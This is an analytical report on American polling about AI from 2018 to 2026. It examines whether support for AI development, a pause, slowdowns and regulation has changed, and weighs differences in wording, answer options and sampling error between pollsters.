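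The supplement does offer indirect evidence about whether support changed. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used it to study who favours restrictions. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support both slowing development and banning some systems, and so were people who trusted the government. People who trusted AI companies or the technology itself were less likely to. The main survey found that people saw AI as more threatening in 2023 than in 2021, so support for slowing it may well have risen too. But the study compared different people at one time, so it can't establish that people who become more worried also start to want a slowdown.

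### GovAI: from 2018 to early 2023

In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at GovAI, asked Americans how much they supported or opposed the development of AI. This is the earliest poll cited here on that question. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) quotes the results as 41% in support, 22% opposed, and 38% either neutral (28%) or unsure (10%).

The same survey asked whether AI "requires careful management". GovAI repeated the question with 4,000 Americans between 17 January and 8 February 2023. *Preliminary Survey Results* (Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues) compares the two surveys and reports that agreement rose from 83% to 91%. The share who "totally" agreed rose from 52% to 71%, while the share who only tended to agree fell from 31% to 20%.

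Both increases are well beyond sampling error. The 2018 sample included at least the 775 people whom YouGov questioned again in 2023. Even if it was no larger than that, and the design effect was 2 in both years, a rise of about 4 points in overall agreement, or a little over 5 in the share who totally agreed, would have been enough to exceed sampling error. The share of "don't know" answers fell by 6 points, so much of the 8-point rise in overall agreement may reflect people forming an opinion for the first time. The rise in the share who totally agreed is harder to explain that way.

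The researchers acknowledge that the statement's wording encourages people to agree. This inflates the figures in both years, so it has less effect on the change between them. A bigger limitation is that people can mean almost anything by "careful management". An engineer who wants to build superintelligence as quickly as possible could agree with the statement, and so could someone who wants to outlaw it.

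GovAI finished the American survey before OpenAI released GPT-4 and before the open letter calling for a pause, so neither can have caused the increase. But the baseline survey was done nearly five years earlier, so opinion could have shifted well before ChatGPT appeared.

GovAI also surveyed 9,350 people in ten European countries in 2023, including 3,144 in the UK. The results can be loosely compared with a 2017 Eurobarometer survey, run for the European Commission. This is the only comparison here that includes British respondents from both before and after ChatGPT appeared. In 2017, 88% agreed that "AI and robots" needed careful management, and in 2023, 92% said so about AI. The share who totally agreed rose from 53% to 68%. Different organisations ran the surveys, so the 4-point rise in overall agreement means little. The 15-point rise in total agreement is more suggestive, but it combines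 ten countries, so it doesn't show whether opinion changed in Britain.

### Jones: support for development stayed positive

Jason Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, has measured support for AI far more often than anyone else. From 2020 to April 2022 he asked Americans every week how much they opposed or supported the development of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average never fell below the neutral point of 4 in 82 weeks, and the last reading was 4.48.

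Jones stopped the weekly series seven months before ChatGPT came out and started a daily one on 18 April 2024. A computer program now recruits 11 people a day on Prolific and asks how much they agree, on a scale from −3 to +3, with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had responded.

The final weekly reading converts to +0.48 on the new scale, while the first 30 days of the daily series averaged +0.99. That half-point difference could be entirely due to wording, because Jones had replaced a choice between opposing and supporting with a statement that people could agree with, and people tend to agree with statements. Taken at face value, the rise would mean that Americans became keener on AI development in the two years around ChatGPT's release, when Pew was recording a leap in concern. Even with daily data, the series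 provides almost no evidence of how ChatGPT's arrival affected opinion.

The 30-day averages are much better evidence on what happened later. The average for the 30 days to 31 May 2026 was +0.46, about half the starting value. Jones gives margins of error of about 0.05 for these averages, which look too small. Each average covers about 330 people, and the spread of answers implied by Jones's comparison of men and women gives a margin of about 0.18. Even with that wider margin, the fall of 0.53 exceeds the roughly 0.25 that sampling noise could explain.

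According to Jones's analysis, support rose until 18 April 2025, give or take a few weeks, and has since fallen by nearly one point a year. Jones calls the analysis speculative, and it depends on fitting two straight lines to noisy data. People who explained their answers increasingly mentioned water or electricity, so some of the newer opposition may be about the resources AI uses. Jones expects the average to reach roughly zero in December 2026 and turn negative in 2027.

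People could lean towards supporting AI development while half the country was more concerned than excited, partly because the two surveys asked different questions. Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, whereas Jones asks about support for a broad activity that includes medical research as well as chatbots. A person can think that AI research should continue and still feel uneasy about AI in daily life. The average support was also lukewarm. At +0.46, it lies between "neither" and "somewhat agree", and many individuals will have answered below zero.

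Jones surveyed Prolific users, who see less risk in AI than the Sentience Institute's main sample does, so the averages probably overstate how favourably the country as a whole views AI. The direction of change is more reliable than the level, provided the mix of Prolific users has stayed about the same.

Jones goes too far in concluding that rapid AI development has "*not yet* engendered a desire to pause". The survey contains no question about a pause. Many people who backed a six-month pause in YouGov's polls may also have agreed that AI should be developed further afterward.

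The timing of the two series is harder to reconcile. Pew's jump came during Jones's two-year gap, and Jones's figure has fallen since April 2025 while Pew's has hardly moved. One possible explanation is that Pew's question doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 gives the same answer in 2026 even if they have become much more worried, while on Jones's scale they can move from +1 to −2. Or Prolific users, who started out more comfortable with AI than most Americans, may now be getting closer to everyone else's level of worry.

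### Why the comparison can't name the cause

Comparing surveys from late 2021 and the summer of 2023 can show that opinion changed, but not which event in between changed it. In 2022, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, publicly suggested that an AI system might be sentient, which could have affected answers about banning sentient AI in particular. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out the same year. After ChatGPT came GPT-4, the open letter and months of news coverage about human extinction. Respondents to the 2023 AIMS survey reported seeing more stories and other material about AI than those in 2021, but both ChatGPT and warnings about it would have increased that exposure.

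Isolating ChatGPT's influence would require a group of similar Americans who lived through the same months without hearing about it, but the whole country heard about it at about the same time. Comparing users with non-users wouldn't solve the problem, because enthusiasts were more likely to try it. Direct experience might also be the wrong thing to look at. In the 2021 AIMS data, exposure to stories and information about AI significantly predicted how much moral consideration people gave to AIs, but owning an AI or robotic device did not.

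Pew's December 2022 poll is the best available evidence. If ChatGPT's release alone had alarmed people, the poll might have shown some sign of it within two weeks, but it showed none. Opinion could still have changed more slowly, as millions more people tried the chatbot or saw it in use, or in response to the public argument about AI risk that began in earnest the following March. Pew has no reading between December and the summer, so its polls can't separate these two effects.

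## Has American support for a pause risen since 2023?

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities found that 51% of American adults supported a pause on some AI research. In August 2025, Verasight found that 67% supported a pause. The 16-point difference may not reflect a rise in support, because the two organisations asked about different pauses, used different wording, and drew their samples in different ways.

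YouGov asked the first pause question on 3 April 2023 and asked about a pause again later that month, in June and in August. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reported another version of the question, asked by Rethink Priorities, a think tank. In July the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) paid YouGov to ask voters about a compulsory pause. AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Want Rules on Deep Fakes, International Standards* gives the result only as "about half" against "one-quarter", but AI Impacts lists the exact figures. Verasight paid for its own poll two years later.

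| Date | Pollster | Sponsor | Sample | Proposal | Support | Oppose | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | YouGov | YouGov | 20,810 adults | Six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, citing the open letter | 69% | 13% | 18% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | YouGov | YouGov | About 333 adult citizens | Same pause, no introduction | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | YouGov | YouGov | About 333 adult citizens | Same pause, citing the letter | 61% | 19% | 20% |
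| 7–11 April 2023 | YouGov | YouGov | About 333 adult citizens | Same pause, citing the letter and its critics | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 14 or 21 April 2023 | Elsey and Moss | Rethink Priorities | 2,444 adults | Pause on certain kinds of AI research, citing technology leaders on both sides | 51% | 25% | 4%, plus 20% neutral |
| 1–5 June 2023 | YouGov | YouGov | 2,000 adult citizens | Six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, no introduction | 56% | 20% | 23% |
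| 18–21 July 2023 | YouGov | AIPI | 1,001 voters | Legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% | 26% |
| 21–27 August 2023 | YouGov | YouGov | 1,000 adult citizens | Six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 57% | 19% | 23% |
| 30 July–4 August 2025 | Verasight | Verasight | 1,509 adults | Temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% | 16% | 17% |

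Some of the "unsure" figures are what remains after subtracting the other answers from 100%. Rethink Priorities has given both 14 and 21 April as the date of its poll. The Sentience Institute also asked YouGov's question in the summer of 2023, but with a different panel and different questions around it.

In every row, supporters outnumber opponents by about two to one or more. The table has no polls between August 2023 and the summer of 2025, or after that summer, though pollsters may well have asked about a pause in those periods. The closest questions from 2024 and 2026, discussed below, are about regulation, bans on research, and slowing or stopping development.

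### Five months of one question

In its simplest wording, YouGov asked whether people would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". It used those exact words in April and June 2023 and appears to have used them again in August. Support was 57% in April, 56% in June and 57% in August.

This is the only proper trend in the table, and it is flat. The April figure comes from a third of a 1,000-person sample, so a change of less than about 6 points by June could have been chance. The comparison between June and August is more precise. YouGov's margins of error, 2.6 points for June and about 4 for August, imply that the true change over the summer was between a 4-point fall and a 6-point rise.

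In YouGov's published list of questions for the June survey, the pause question comes just after a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", which 55% of respondents agreed with. The statement had little visible effect on support for a pause, though it might have been expected to increase it. However, the April groups had also answered questions about human extinction before the pause question.

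Total support stayed flat, but supporters seem to have become more strongly in favor. The share who strongly supported a pause rose from 30% in June to 36% in August, while the share who somewhat supported one fell from 26% to 22%. After weighting, a 6-point change in strong support is more than these two samples would usually produce by chance. But the August poll also included questions about how concerned people were about 15 uses of AI, including deepfakes and political propaganda. If those questions came first, they could have led some mild supporters to say they strongly supported a pause even though their views on it hadn't changed.

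### Rethink Priorities' more neutral question

Rethink Priorities wanted to know whether YouGov's result would hold with a less leading question. Its researchers worried about "demand effects", in which respondents give the answer they think the pollster wants. YouGov's question opened with 1,000 technology leaders warning of "profound risks", which hinted fairly strongly at an expected answer.

They changed the wording in two ways. Where YouGov had mentioned more than 1,000 signatories, they wrote only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter. They also briefly described the opposing view and attributed it to "other technology leaders", so that both sides appeared to have experts behind them. YouGov's own balanced version had quoted unnamed critics.

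Support was 51%, with 25% opposed. Elsey and Moss suggest that their more neutral framing may explain why this is lower than YouGov's figures. Framing may be part of the reason, but in YouGov's small experiment, support was only one percentage point lower when the question included the critics' case. I find two other explanations at least as convincing.

First, the polls offered different answer options. Rethink Priorities let people say they were neutral, and 20% did. YouGov offered no such option, so anyone without a firm view had to pick a side or choose "not sure". If three in ten of the neutral respondents had instead chosen support, Rethink Priorities would have matched YouGov's 57%.

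The second is the sample. Rethink Priorities (2023) recruited 2,523 people on Prolific, a platform for paid studies, and kept the 2,444 who completed the survey and passed its attention checks. It then used multilevel regression and poststratification. This method uses a statistical model to estimate how answers vary with traits such as age, sex, race, education, income, party and state. It then predicts the answer for each combination of traits and weights each prediction by the number of Americans with that combination.

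The method works well when those traits explain why the sample differs from the country, but with Prolific they may not. In the Sentience Institute's 2024 comparison, support for a ban on sentient AI was 9 points lower on Prolific than in the main sample, and demographics did not reliably explain the gap in attitudes. Rethink Priorities' 51% is also 9 points below YouGov's balanced version. The match could be a coincidence, but the Sentience Institute comparison shows that the choice of panel alone could produce a gap of this size.

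Other answers in the survey complicate that explanation. Rethink Priorities found that 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 9% in a Monmouth University telephone poll that January. That is consistent with a sample comfortable with technology, though Monmouth had described AI in more sinister terms, as computers that can "think for themselves". Yet 70% of Rethink Priorities' respondents wanted a federal agency to regulate AI, compared with 55% in Monmouth's poll, so they weren't simply less inclined to support restrictions.

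Rethink Priorities concluded that support for a pause was "robust across different framings and surveys". This is true in the sense that supporters always outnumbered opponents, but the level of support, which is needed to measure a trend, was much less stable.

The think tank called the results preliminary and warned that questions about such an unfamiliar subject might elicit "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot when asked. In the same survey, 72% said they worried about the negative effects of AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives. People can favour a pause without worrying much, but the wording of a question more easily influences opinions held this weakly.

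### A pause with the force of law

AIPI's question was the first in the table to include enforcement. Among voters, 49% supported "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research". The margin of error was 3.3 points, so true support could have been slightly above or below half.

YouGov ran AIPI's July survey on its own panel, between its June and August polls. Support for a pause was 56% in June, 49% in July and 57% in August. The swings are too large for chance, but differences between the surveys can explain them without any event that July. AIPI polled voters rather than adult citizens, and it proposed a different pause. YouGov had asked about a six-month pause on "some kinds" of AI development, which could be voluntary and limited, while AIPI's pause was compulsory and had no stated length.

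The other answers in AIPI's survey support this reading. Among the same 1,001 voters, 72% wanted to slow AI development, and 62% agreed that it would be good if progress "was stopped or significantly slowed". Of the seven policies AI Impacts lists from the survey, from labels on AI-generated images to controls on the supply of specialised chips, the pause had the least support and the most opposition. A rule that developers must demonstrate an advanced model's safety before releasing it won by 65% to 11%, although respondents had read brief arguments before answering that question.

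AIPI campaigns for restrictions on AI, but its poll produced the lowest figure in the table. The question's wording did not make a pause sound easy.

### Verasight's 67%

Verasight began its question by telling respondents that "some experts" wanted to pause work on AI able to beat people at most tasks. The pause would last until stronger regulations were in place. Of the 1,509 adults who answered, 36% strongly favoured the idea and 31% somewhat favoured it, while 11% somewhat opposed it and 5% strongly opposed it.

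Verasight's panel is part probability-based and part opt-in. The firm recruits people by randomly selecting postal addresses, by texting randomly selected people, and through targeted online recruitment. It weighted this survey by age, race, sex, income, education, region and whether people live in a metropolitan area, but not by party or past vote, which YouGov uses. Leaving them out probably matters little for this question, because Rethink Priorities found no partisan difference in support for a pause in 2023.

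Strong support was 36% in both Verasight's poll and YouGov's August 2023 poll. The polls differed only in mild support, which was 31% in Verasight's and 22% in YouGov's. If Americans had become much more determined to halt advanced AI, strong support would probably have risen. Mild supporters are also the people most likely to be won over by a question that is easier to agree with.

### Can support have risen from 51% to 67%?

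The 16-point gap between the Rethink Priorities and Verasight polls is too large to be due to chance. Even with a generous allowance for weighting, two samples of these sizes should differ by no more than about 4 points if nothing else has changed.

Using 51% as the baseline is a problem because the choice of starting poll determines most of the apparent trend. Measured from YouGov's first poll, support fell 2 points, from 69% to 67%. Measured from YouGov's plain question in June 2023, it rose 11 points, and from AIPI's, 18 points. All of these baselines date from the same four months.

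Much of the 16-point gap between Rethink Priorities and Verasight already existed between pollsters in April 2023. Support that month was 57% to 61% across YouGov's three versions of the question, 6 to 10 points higher than in the Rethink Priorities poll. The two organisations polled within about two weeks of each other, so differences in panel, answer options and wording are more likely to explain the gap between them than a sudden change in opinion. Verasight, like YouGov, offered no neutral option. Among people who took a side, support was 67% in the Rethink Priorities poll and 80% in Verasight's, which reduces the gap from 16 points to 13. The equivalent figure for YouGov's first poll was 84%.

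YouGov's June 2023 poll is a better baseline because it had a large sample and a plain question. The gap between it and Verasight's poll is 11 points. Two pollsters using identical wording can easily differ by nearly 10 points, so an 11-point gap would be borderline even if Verasight had repeated YouGov's question word for word.

It didn't, and its wording differs in three ways that could each have raised support.

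YouGov's plain question didn't mention anyone who wanted a pause, whereas Verasight's cited "some experts." In YouGov's April experiment, support was 4 points higher when the question cited the technology leaders, though chance could account for the difference. Verasight's endorsement was vaguer, but its question gave no opposing view.

The polls asked about pausing different things. "Some kinds of AI development" might include the chatbot on someone's phone. AI that outperforms humans at most tasks sounds more alarming, but to most people it also sounds like something that doesn't exist yet. In spring 2026, YouGov asked how AI compared with professionals at 22 kinds of work. The share who thought AI was already better was highest for translation, at 47%, and was only 10% for judging court cases. Respondents would give up very little if systems that seem this remote were paused.

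They may even have come to seem more remote. In June 2023, 55% expected AI to be better than professional translators within a decade. By spring 2026, 45% did, and expectations for driving and scientific research had fallen too. This doesn't prove that Verasight's description raised support, because no experiment in the table changed only the kind of AI to be paused. But AIPI's poll shows that changing the proposal and asking about voters instead of citizens could together move the result by 7 or 8 points on a single panel.

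Verasight's pause would end once stronger regulations were in place, which gives people who want regulation a reason to support it. In August 2023, 78% of Americans wanted AI to be more regulated, including many who presumably had no strong feelings about a pause. AIPI's survey suggests how much a condition might raise support. 49% of voters supported a legally enforced pause, while 65% in the same survey supported a rule that models must demonstrate their safety before release. That 16-point difference is as large as the gap that needs explaining, though the safety rule differed from the pause in more than the condition.

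These effects overlap, so they can't simply be added up. Verasight's wording could also have reduced support, because its pause had no fixed end and strong regulations might take Congress years, whereas YouGov's pause would have lasted six months. Even so, the differences between the polls are big enough that they could account for the entire gap even if opinion didn't change. They could also hide a real rise or a modest fall.

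The table provides almost no evidence about whether support has changed since 2023, but it is good evidence that more Americans favour a pause than oppose one when pollsters ask. A majority favoured a six-month pause in all of YouGov's 2023 polls, and a larger majority favoured Verasight's conditional pause in 2025. A plurality, just short of a majority, favoured a compulsory pause of no stated length.

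YouGov could fix this cheaply by putting its June 2023 question to another 2,000 adult citizens. A change of about 4 points would then be unlikely to come from sampling error alone. YouGov would need to keep the statement about extinction risk just before the pause question, or accept that moving it might affect the result.

### Signs of cooling

There is also some evidence of a fall in support. Public First's *What does the public think about AI?* (2025), an American survey that ITIF published, reports "lessening enthusiasm for implementing specific policy options now" and says more people saw the policies as "just bad ideas". This evidence has one advantage over the rise from 51% to 67%, which is that it comes from a firm that has surveyed Americans about AI policy repeatedly. The survey also found Americans torn over whether slowing AI development was possible, and whether it was worth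 doing if it let China take the lead.

The statement covers a list of policies, so enthusiasm could have fallen for most of them while support for slowing or pausing AI stayed the same. Trump voters in the survey were more likely to support slowing AI research, while Democrats wanted stronger government safety nets, so the policies appealed to different people.

The firm's earlier figures on banning research show how hard such comparisons can be. Public First (2023) surveyed 2,052 American adults between 8 and 19 March 2023 and asked them to rate several policies from 1, a very bad idea, to 7, a very good one. 24% rated "Banning new research into AI" a good idea and 48% rated it a bad one. In the same survey, 33% wanted to slow AI development, 11% wanted to accelerate it and 39% wanted to keep it at around the same pace.

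The Center for Data Innovation's *Americans Divided on Whether AI Will Make Things Better or Worse* (2024) reported results for the same ban and two other policies from the 2023 list. The center worked with Public First on its British survey that year, so the firm may have run this one too.

| Policy | 2023: good idea | 2023: bad idea | 2024: good idea | 2024: bad idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banning new research into AI | 24% | 48% | 22% | 35% |
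| A new tax on AI models | 33% | 35% | 24% | 32% |
| More government funding for AI research | 31% | 41% | 22% | 34% |

Support for a research ban fell by 2 points, which is within the range of chance for two samples of about 2,000. Opposition fell by 13 points, but this is weak evidence of a softening towards a ban, because the share of people who took either side fell by 12 to 16 points on all three policies. Support for funding AI research fell too, and it is hard to see why the public would lose interest in funding the research just as it became less hostile to banning it.

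A change in the answer options would explain this better. If the 2024 survey added a way to avoid choosing, such as calling a policy a good idea for later, the shares answering "good" and "bad" would both fall across the list. Public First's 2025 survey emphasized implementing policies "now", which suggests options of that kind. I wouldn't infer a trend in either direction from the ban figures.

The 2023 polls show that support depends heavily on a pause being temporary. In March 2023, a quarter of Americans told Public First that they liked the idea of banning new AI research. Within a few weeks, well over half supported a six-month pause in a YouGov poll. AI Impacts reviewed the polls that September and concluded that most people supported a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI. Scope explains part of the difference, since Public First asked about banning all new research and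 YouGov asked about pausing only "some kinds" of development. These results don't cover proposals to ban only superintelligence, which other polls have asked about.

YouGov's question about regulation comes closest to being tracked from 2023 to 2026. In August 2023, 52% of respondents wanted AI to be much more regulated and 26% somewhat more, or 78% in total. In the survey that ended on 2 April 2026, the figures were 48% and 27%, or 75% in total. With about 1,000 respondents each time, neither the 3-point drop in the total nor the 4-point drop in "much more" is large enough to rule out chance.

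That counts mildly against a surge in support for restrictions, but the question is poorly suited to detecting one. In 2023, nine in ten of those with an opinion already wanted more regulation, so few of them could switch to that view. The meaning of "more" also depends on how much regulation exists at the time. A person who wanted a moderate amount could have answered "more" in 2023 and "no change" in 2026 because some regulation had been introduced in between.

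Other answers to YouGov did shift over the same period. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country rose from 54% in June 2023 to 64% in spring 2026, much more than chance would explain, and the questions were worded almost identically. Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that people who expected AI to do more harm were more likely to support a pause, so growing fear for jobs might be expected to increase support, though people who fear for their jobs might prefer retraining or a tax on AI companies to a halt in research.

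The share who never used AI tools also fell, from 42% to 26%. In YouGov's April 2023 experiment, frequent users were at least as likely as other Americans to support a pause, more likely to oppose one and much less likely to be unsure. If that still holds, wider use will have moved some unsure people to support a pause and others to oppose one. A later poll could then show higher support than in 2023 partly because more people have an opinion.

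In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A pause falls between slowing and stopping because it stops some development temporarily. Someone who rejects a full stop could still accept a six-month pause.

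## Do more Americans now think AI is moving too fast?

In 2026, four national polls asked Americans about the pace of AI, and in each one between 63% and 71% thought it was too fast. That share is probably larger than in 2023, but the evidence for a rise is thin because none of the four polls has an earlier result for the same question.

Pollsters have tracked broader unease about AI for longer. In several poll series, it has risen since early 2025 by more than chance can explain. But in three of the four series that go back to 2023, the latest result is about the same as the first.

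### What happens when people can answer "not sure"

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of Americans surveyed in February thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% at about the right pace and 2% too slowly. The other 16% were not sure.

An Economist/YouGov poll in early May found a higher figure. YouGov (2026) reported that 71% thought AI was moving too fast, 27% about right and 2% too slow. Those answers add up to 100%, so people without a view apparently had to pick one. When the poll covered the subject again three weeks later, YouGov (2026) reported 65% for too quickly, 22% for about right and 1% for too slowly. The remaining 12% were presumably unsure.

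Opinion probably didn't change between the two Economist/YouGov polls, taken three weeks apart, but the answer options did. The overall "too fast" share fell by 6 points. The polls questioned about 1,550 and 1,600 people, each with a margin of error of 3.5 points, so a change of more than 4.9 points would normally count as real. But among people who chose one of the three answers, the "too fast" share rose from 71% to 74%, which is well within the range of chance.

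The unsure group came disproportionately from "about right", which lost 5 of its 27 points, while "too fast" lost 6 of its 71. Sampling error makes these losses imprecise, but they suggest that people with no opinion often choose "about right" when they can't answer "not sure". If the 16% who were unsure in Pew's poll had been forced to choose and had split evenly, the share saying "too fast" would have risen from 63% to 71%, the same as in the first Economist/YouGov poll.

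AP-NORC ran the most recent poll, questioning 2,140 adults on a probability panel between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI technology in the US was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that 27% thought the pace was about right. Only about 1% gave no answer, so AP-NORC's 64% is a weaker result than Pew's 63%.

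| Poll, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer | Too fast, among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% | 71% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

In the last column, AP-NORC's figure is 6 to 10 points below the others. The type of panel doesn't explain the gap, since Pew also uses a probability panel and has the highest figure. The wording might, because AP-NORC asked about AI "in the U.S.", which could make respondents think of competition with China. That would fit the unusually large share who thought development was too slow.

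Politics could also explain part of the gap between AP-NORC and the early May poll. By late September the heads of the big AI companies had called for a slowdown, and President Trump had pushed back, citing China. Most of the gap is among Republicans, 54% of whom told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast, compared with 68% in the May poll. But two pollsters can differ by nearly 10 points on identical wording, so the table is not evidence that fewer Americans thought AI was moving too fast by the autumn. There is also no sign that the chief executives had won more of the public over to their view.

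The Sentience Institute's 49% is the only 2023 figure available for comparison. About 18% of its respondents gave none of the three answers, close to the 16% in Pew's survey, so the "not sure" effect shouldn't distort this comparison much. The 14-point gap between 49% and 63% is larger than two pollsters using the same words would normally produce. The institute's survey was also about the risks of AI, which if anything should have raised its figure. A rise is therefore likely, but differences in the question and the panel could still account for a good part of the gap.

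People who say AI is moving too fast may not have frontier AI in mind. In the same February survey, Pew Research Center (2026) asked people what type of AI they thought of first. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. Some respondents may just be tired of seeing chatbots added to so many apps.

In March 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 51% of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. The 51% is 12 points below Pew's figure for "too quickly" a month earlier, so some people probably expected this speed but still object to it.

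Investment partly determines how fast AI develops. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 54% of Americans thought companies were investing too much in AI, 22% the right amount and 4% too little. The remaining fifth presumably had no view. Excluding them, 68% thought investment was too high, which is similar to the results for pace.

### How many want a slowdown?

Questions about whether AI is moving too fast don't measure what people want done about it. When pollsters have asked directly whether to slow AI down, support has ranged from a third to more than three-quarters, mostly because some pollsters offer a middle answer and others don't.

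The AI Policy Institute reported in 2023 that 72% of voters preferred slowing down AI development. Six months later, Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024) reported only 47%. Verasight gave people arguments for speeding up (better lives and richer economies) and for slowing down (safety risks), then asked where they stood between the two. About half of the 47% fully favoured a slowdown and the rest leaned that way. Another 24% sided with speeding up, and 29% took neither side.

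The 72% and 47% figures come from different kinds of question, so the drop between them can't be read as a collapse in support. In March 2023, four months before the institute's 72% result, Public First found just 33% in favor of slowing down when it offered the option of keeping the pace about the same. The 47% also came from a question with a middle answer, unlike the 72%.

Verasight's results show that such figures mean little in isolation. In January 2024, the firm found that 47% supported slowing AI. In August 2025, it found that 67% supported temporarily pausing work on the most powerful systems, which, taken literally, means that pausing this work had more support than slowing AI down.

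Two polls from 2025 asked respondents to choose between fast and slow AI development, with no middle option. The Axios Harris poll asked whether companies should take their time and "get it right the first time", even if that delays breakthroughs, or go quickly and accept mistakes. According to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% chose slowly and 23% quickly. In December, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters wanted a careful approach to manage risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.

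| Date | Pollster | Slower or more careful | Faster | Other answers | Slower, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Public First | 33% | 11% | 56% | 75% |
| July 2023 | AI Policy Institute/YouGov | 72% | 8% or 12% | 16–20% | 86–90% |
| January 2024 | Verasight | 47% | 24% | 29% | 66% |
| May 2025 | Axios Harris | 77% | 23% | None | 77% |
| December 2025 | Fox News | About 80% | About 20% | None | About 80% |

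Excluding people who didn't take a side narrows the range, but the last column still shows no trend over time. The wording of the two 2025 questions also makes the cautious option easy to choose. Hardly anyone opposes getting it right, and someone content with the present speed could describe that speed as careful.

The share of Americans who want AI to move faster is more informative. It never exceeds a quarter, even in the Fox News poll, which presented going fast as a way to beat China. Americans disagree about whether to slow AI down or leave its pace alone, but few want it to speed up.

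In September 2026, CBS News distinguished between slowing AI and stopping it, which most of these questions don't do. Most Americans wanted development slowed but not stopped. In 2023, the AI Policy Institute had combined the two in a single statement.

Most people in the CBS poll also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm humans. The poll found both pessimism about AI and optimism about its use in science. People who see both a serious danger and a serious benefit may well prefer slowing AI down to stopping it altogether.

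### The questions that pollsters repeated

None of these pollsters has published results from a slowdown question repeated over several years. Several have repeated broader questions about whether AI will do harm and how much people worry about it.

YouGov found in April 2023 that 46% of Americans were concerned that AI could end the human race. YouGov (2025) reported 37% for March 2025 and 43% for June. The share who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025, 41% in April and 47% in June, and was 46% in spring 2026.

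Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% chose "more harm" in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The most common answer in 2026 was "equal amounts", at 52%.

In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026.

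In February–March 2026, 42% of respondents to an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey expected AI to have a negative impact on the US over the next ten years. When the center asked again in June–July, the share was 39%.

The next table compares each change with how much sampling error could produce. The YouGov rows use an assumed margin of error of about 4 points, the figure published for June 2025, for every wave except April 2023.

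| Question | Period | Change | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov: AI could end the human race | April 2023 to March 2025 | −9 | About 4 |
| | March to June 2025 | +6 | 5.6 |
| YouGov: negative effects on society | December 2024 to March 2025 | +6 | 5.6 |
| | March to April 2025 | +1 | 5.6 |
| | April to June 2025 | +6 | 5.6 |
| | June 2025 to April 2026 | −1 | 5.6 |
| Gallup: more harm than good | 2023 to 2025 | −9 | Not published |
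| | 2025 to 2026 | +8 | Not published |
| Quinnipiac University: more harm in daily life | April 2025 to March 2026 | +11 | 4.7 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: negative impact on the US | February–March to June–July 2026 | −2 | 4.8 |

Gallup's article gives no margin of error, but the changes it reports are almost certainly real. An 8-point change would not be statistically significant only if each survey's margin of error were above 5.7 points. Even with a design effect of 2, a margin that large would mean each survey had fewer than 600 respondents.

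The changes from one YouGov poll to the next are less certain. Three of them pass by less than half a point, so rounding alone could reverse that result. The total rise of 13 points in negative expectations between December 2024 and June 2025 is much more certain.

YouGov also reported that between March and June 2025 the shares of people "very concerned" about dependence on technology, the loss of human creativity, deepfakes and the decline of face-to-face contact each rose by 5 points. All four increases come from the same two samples, so they are weaker evidence of growing concern than four separate polls would be. If the June sample happened to include slightly too many worried people, all four figures would have risen together.

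In YouGov's polls, the share of Americans with negative expectations of AI levelled off after June 2025. The share with positive expectations rose from 26% to 31%, about as much as chance could produce. The share with little or no trust in AI to provide accurate information rose from 43% to 50% in the spring of 2025 but was down to 45% a year later.

Quinnipiac's 11-point rise in "more harm" answers is the most convincing single result. Quinnipiac's interviewers phone randomly selected numbers and speak to people, so the rise can't come from bots or from people clicking through a web survey for the reward. Part of the rise comes from people forming an opinion, since the share without one fell from 18% to 11%. But among those with an opinion, "more harm" still rose from 54% to 62%, which is too large a change to be due to chance.

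The two pollsters disagree about whether workers have become more worried about their own jobs. YouGov has asked workers since July 2023 how concerned they are about AI costing them their job or some of their hours. The share who were concerned was 34% or 35% in four successive readings, and 36% in spring 2026. Quinnipiac asked employed people whether AI might make their jobs obsolete, and concern rose from 21% in April 2025 to 30% in March 2026. It polled about 800 employed people, so that rise is also larger than chance would explain. Perhaps losing some hours to AI always seemed plausible to workers, while having their jobs become obsolete seemed far-fetched until recently.

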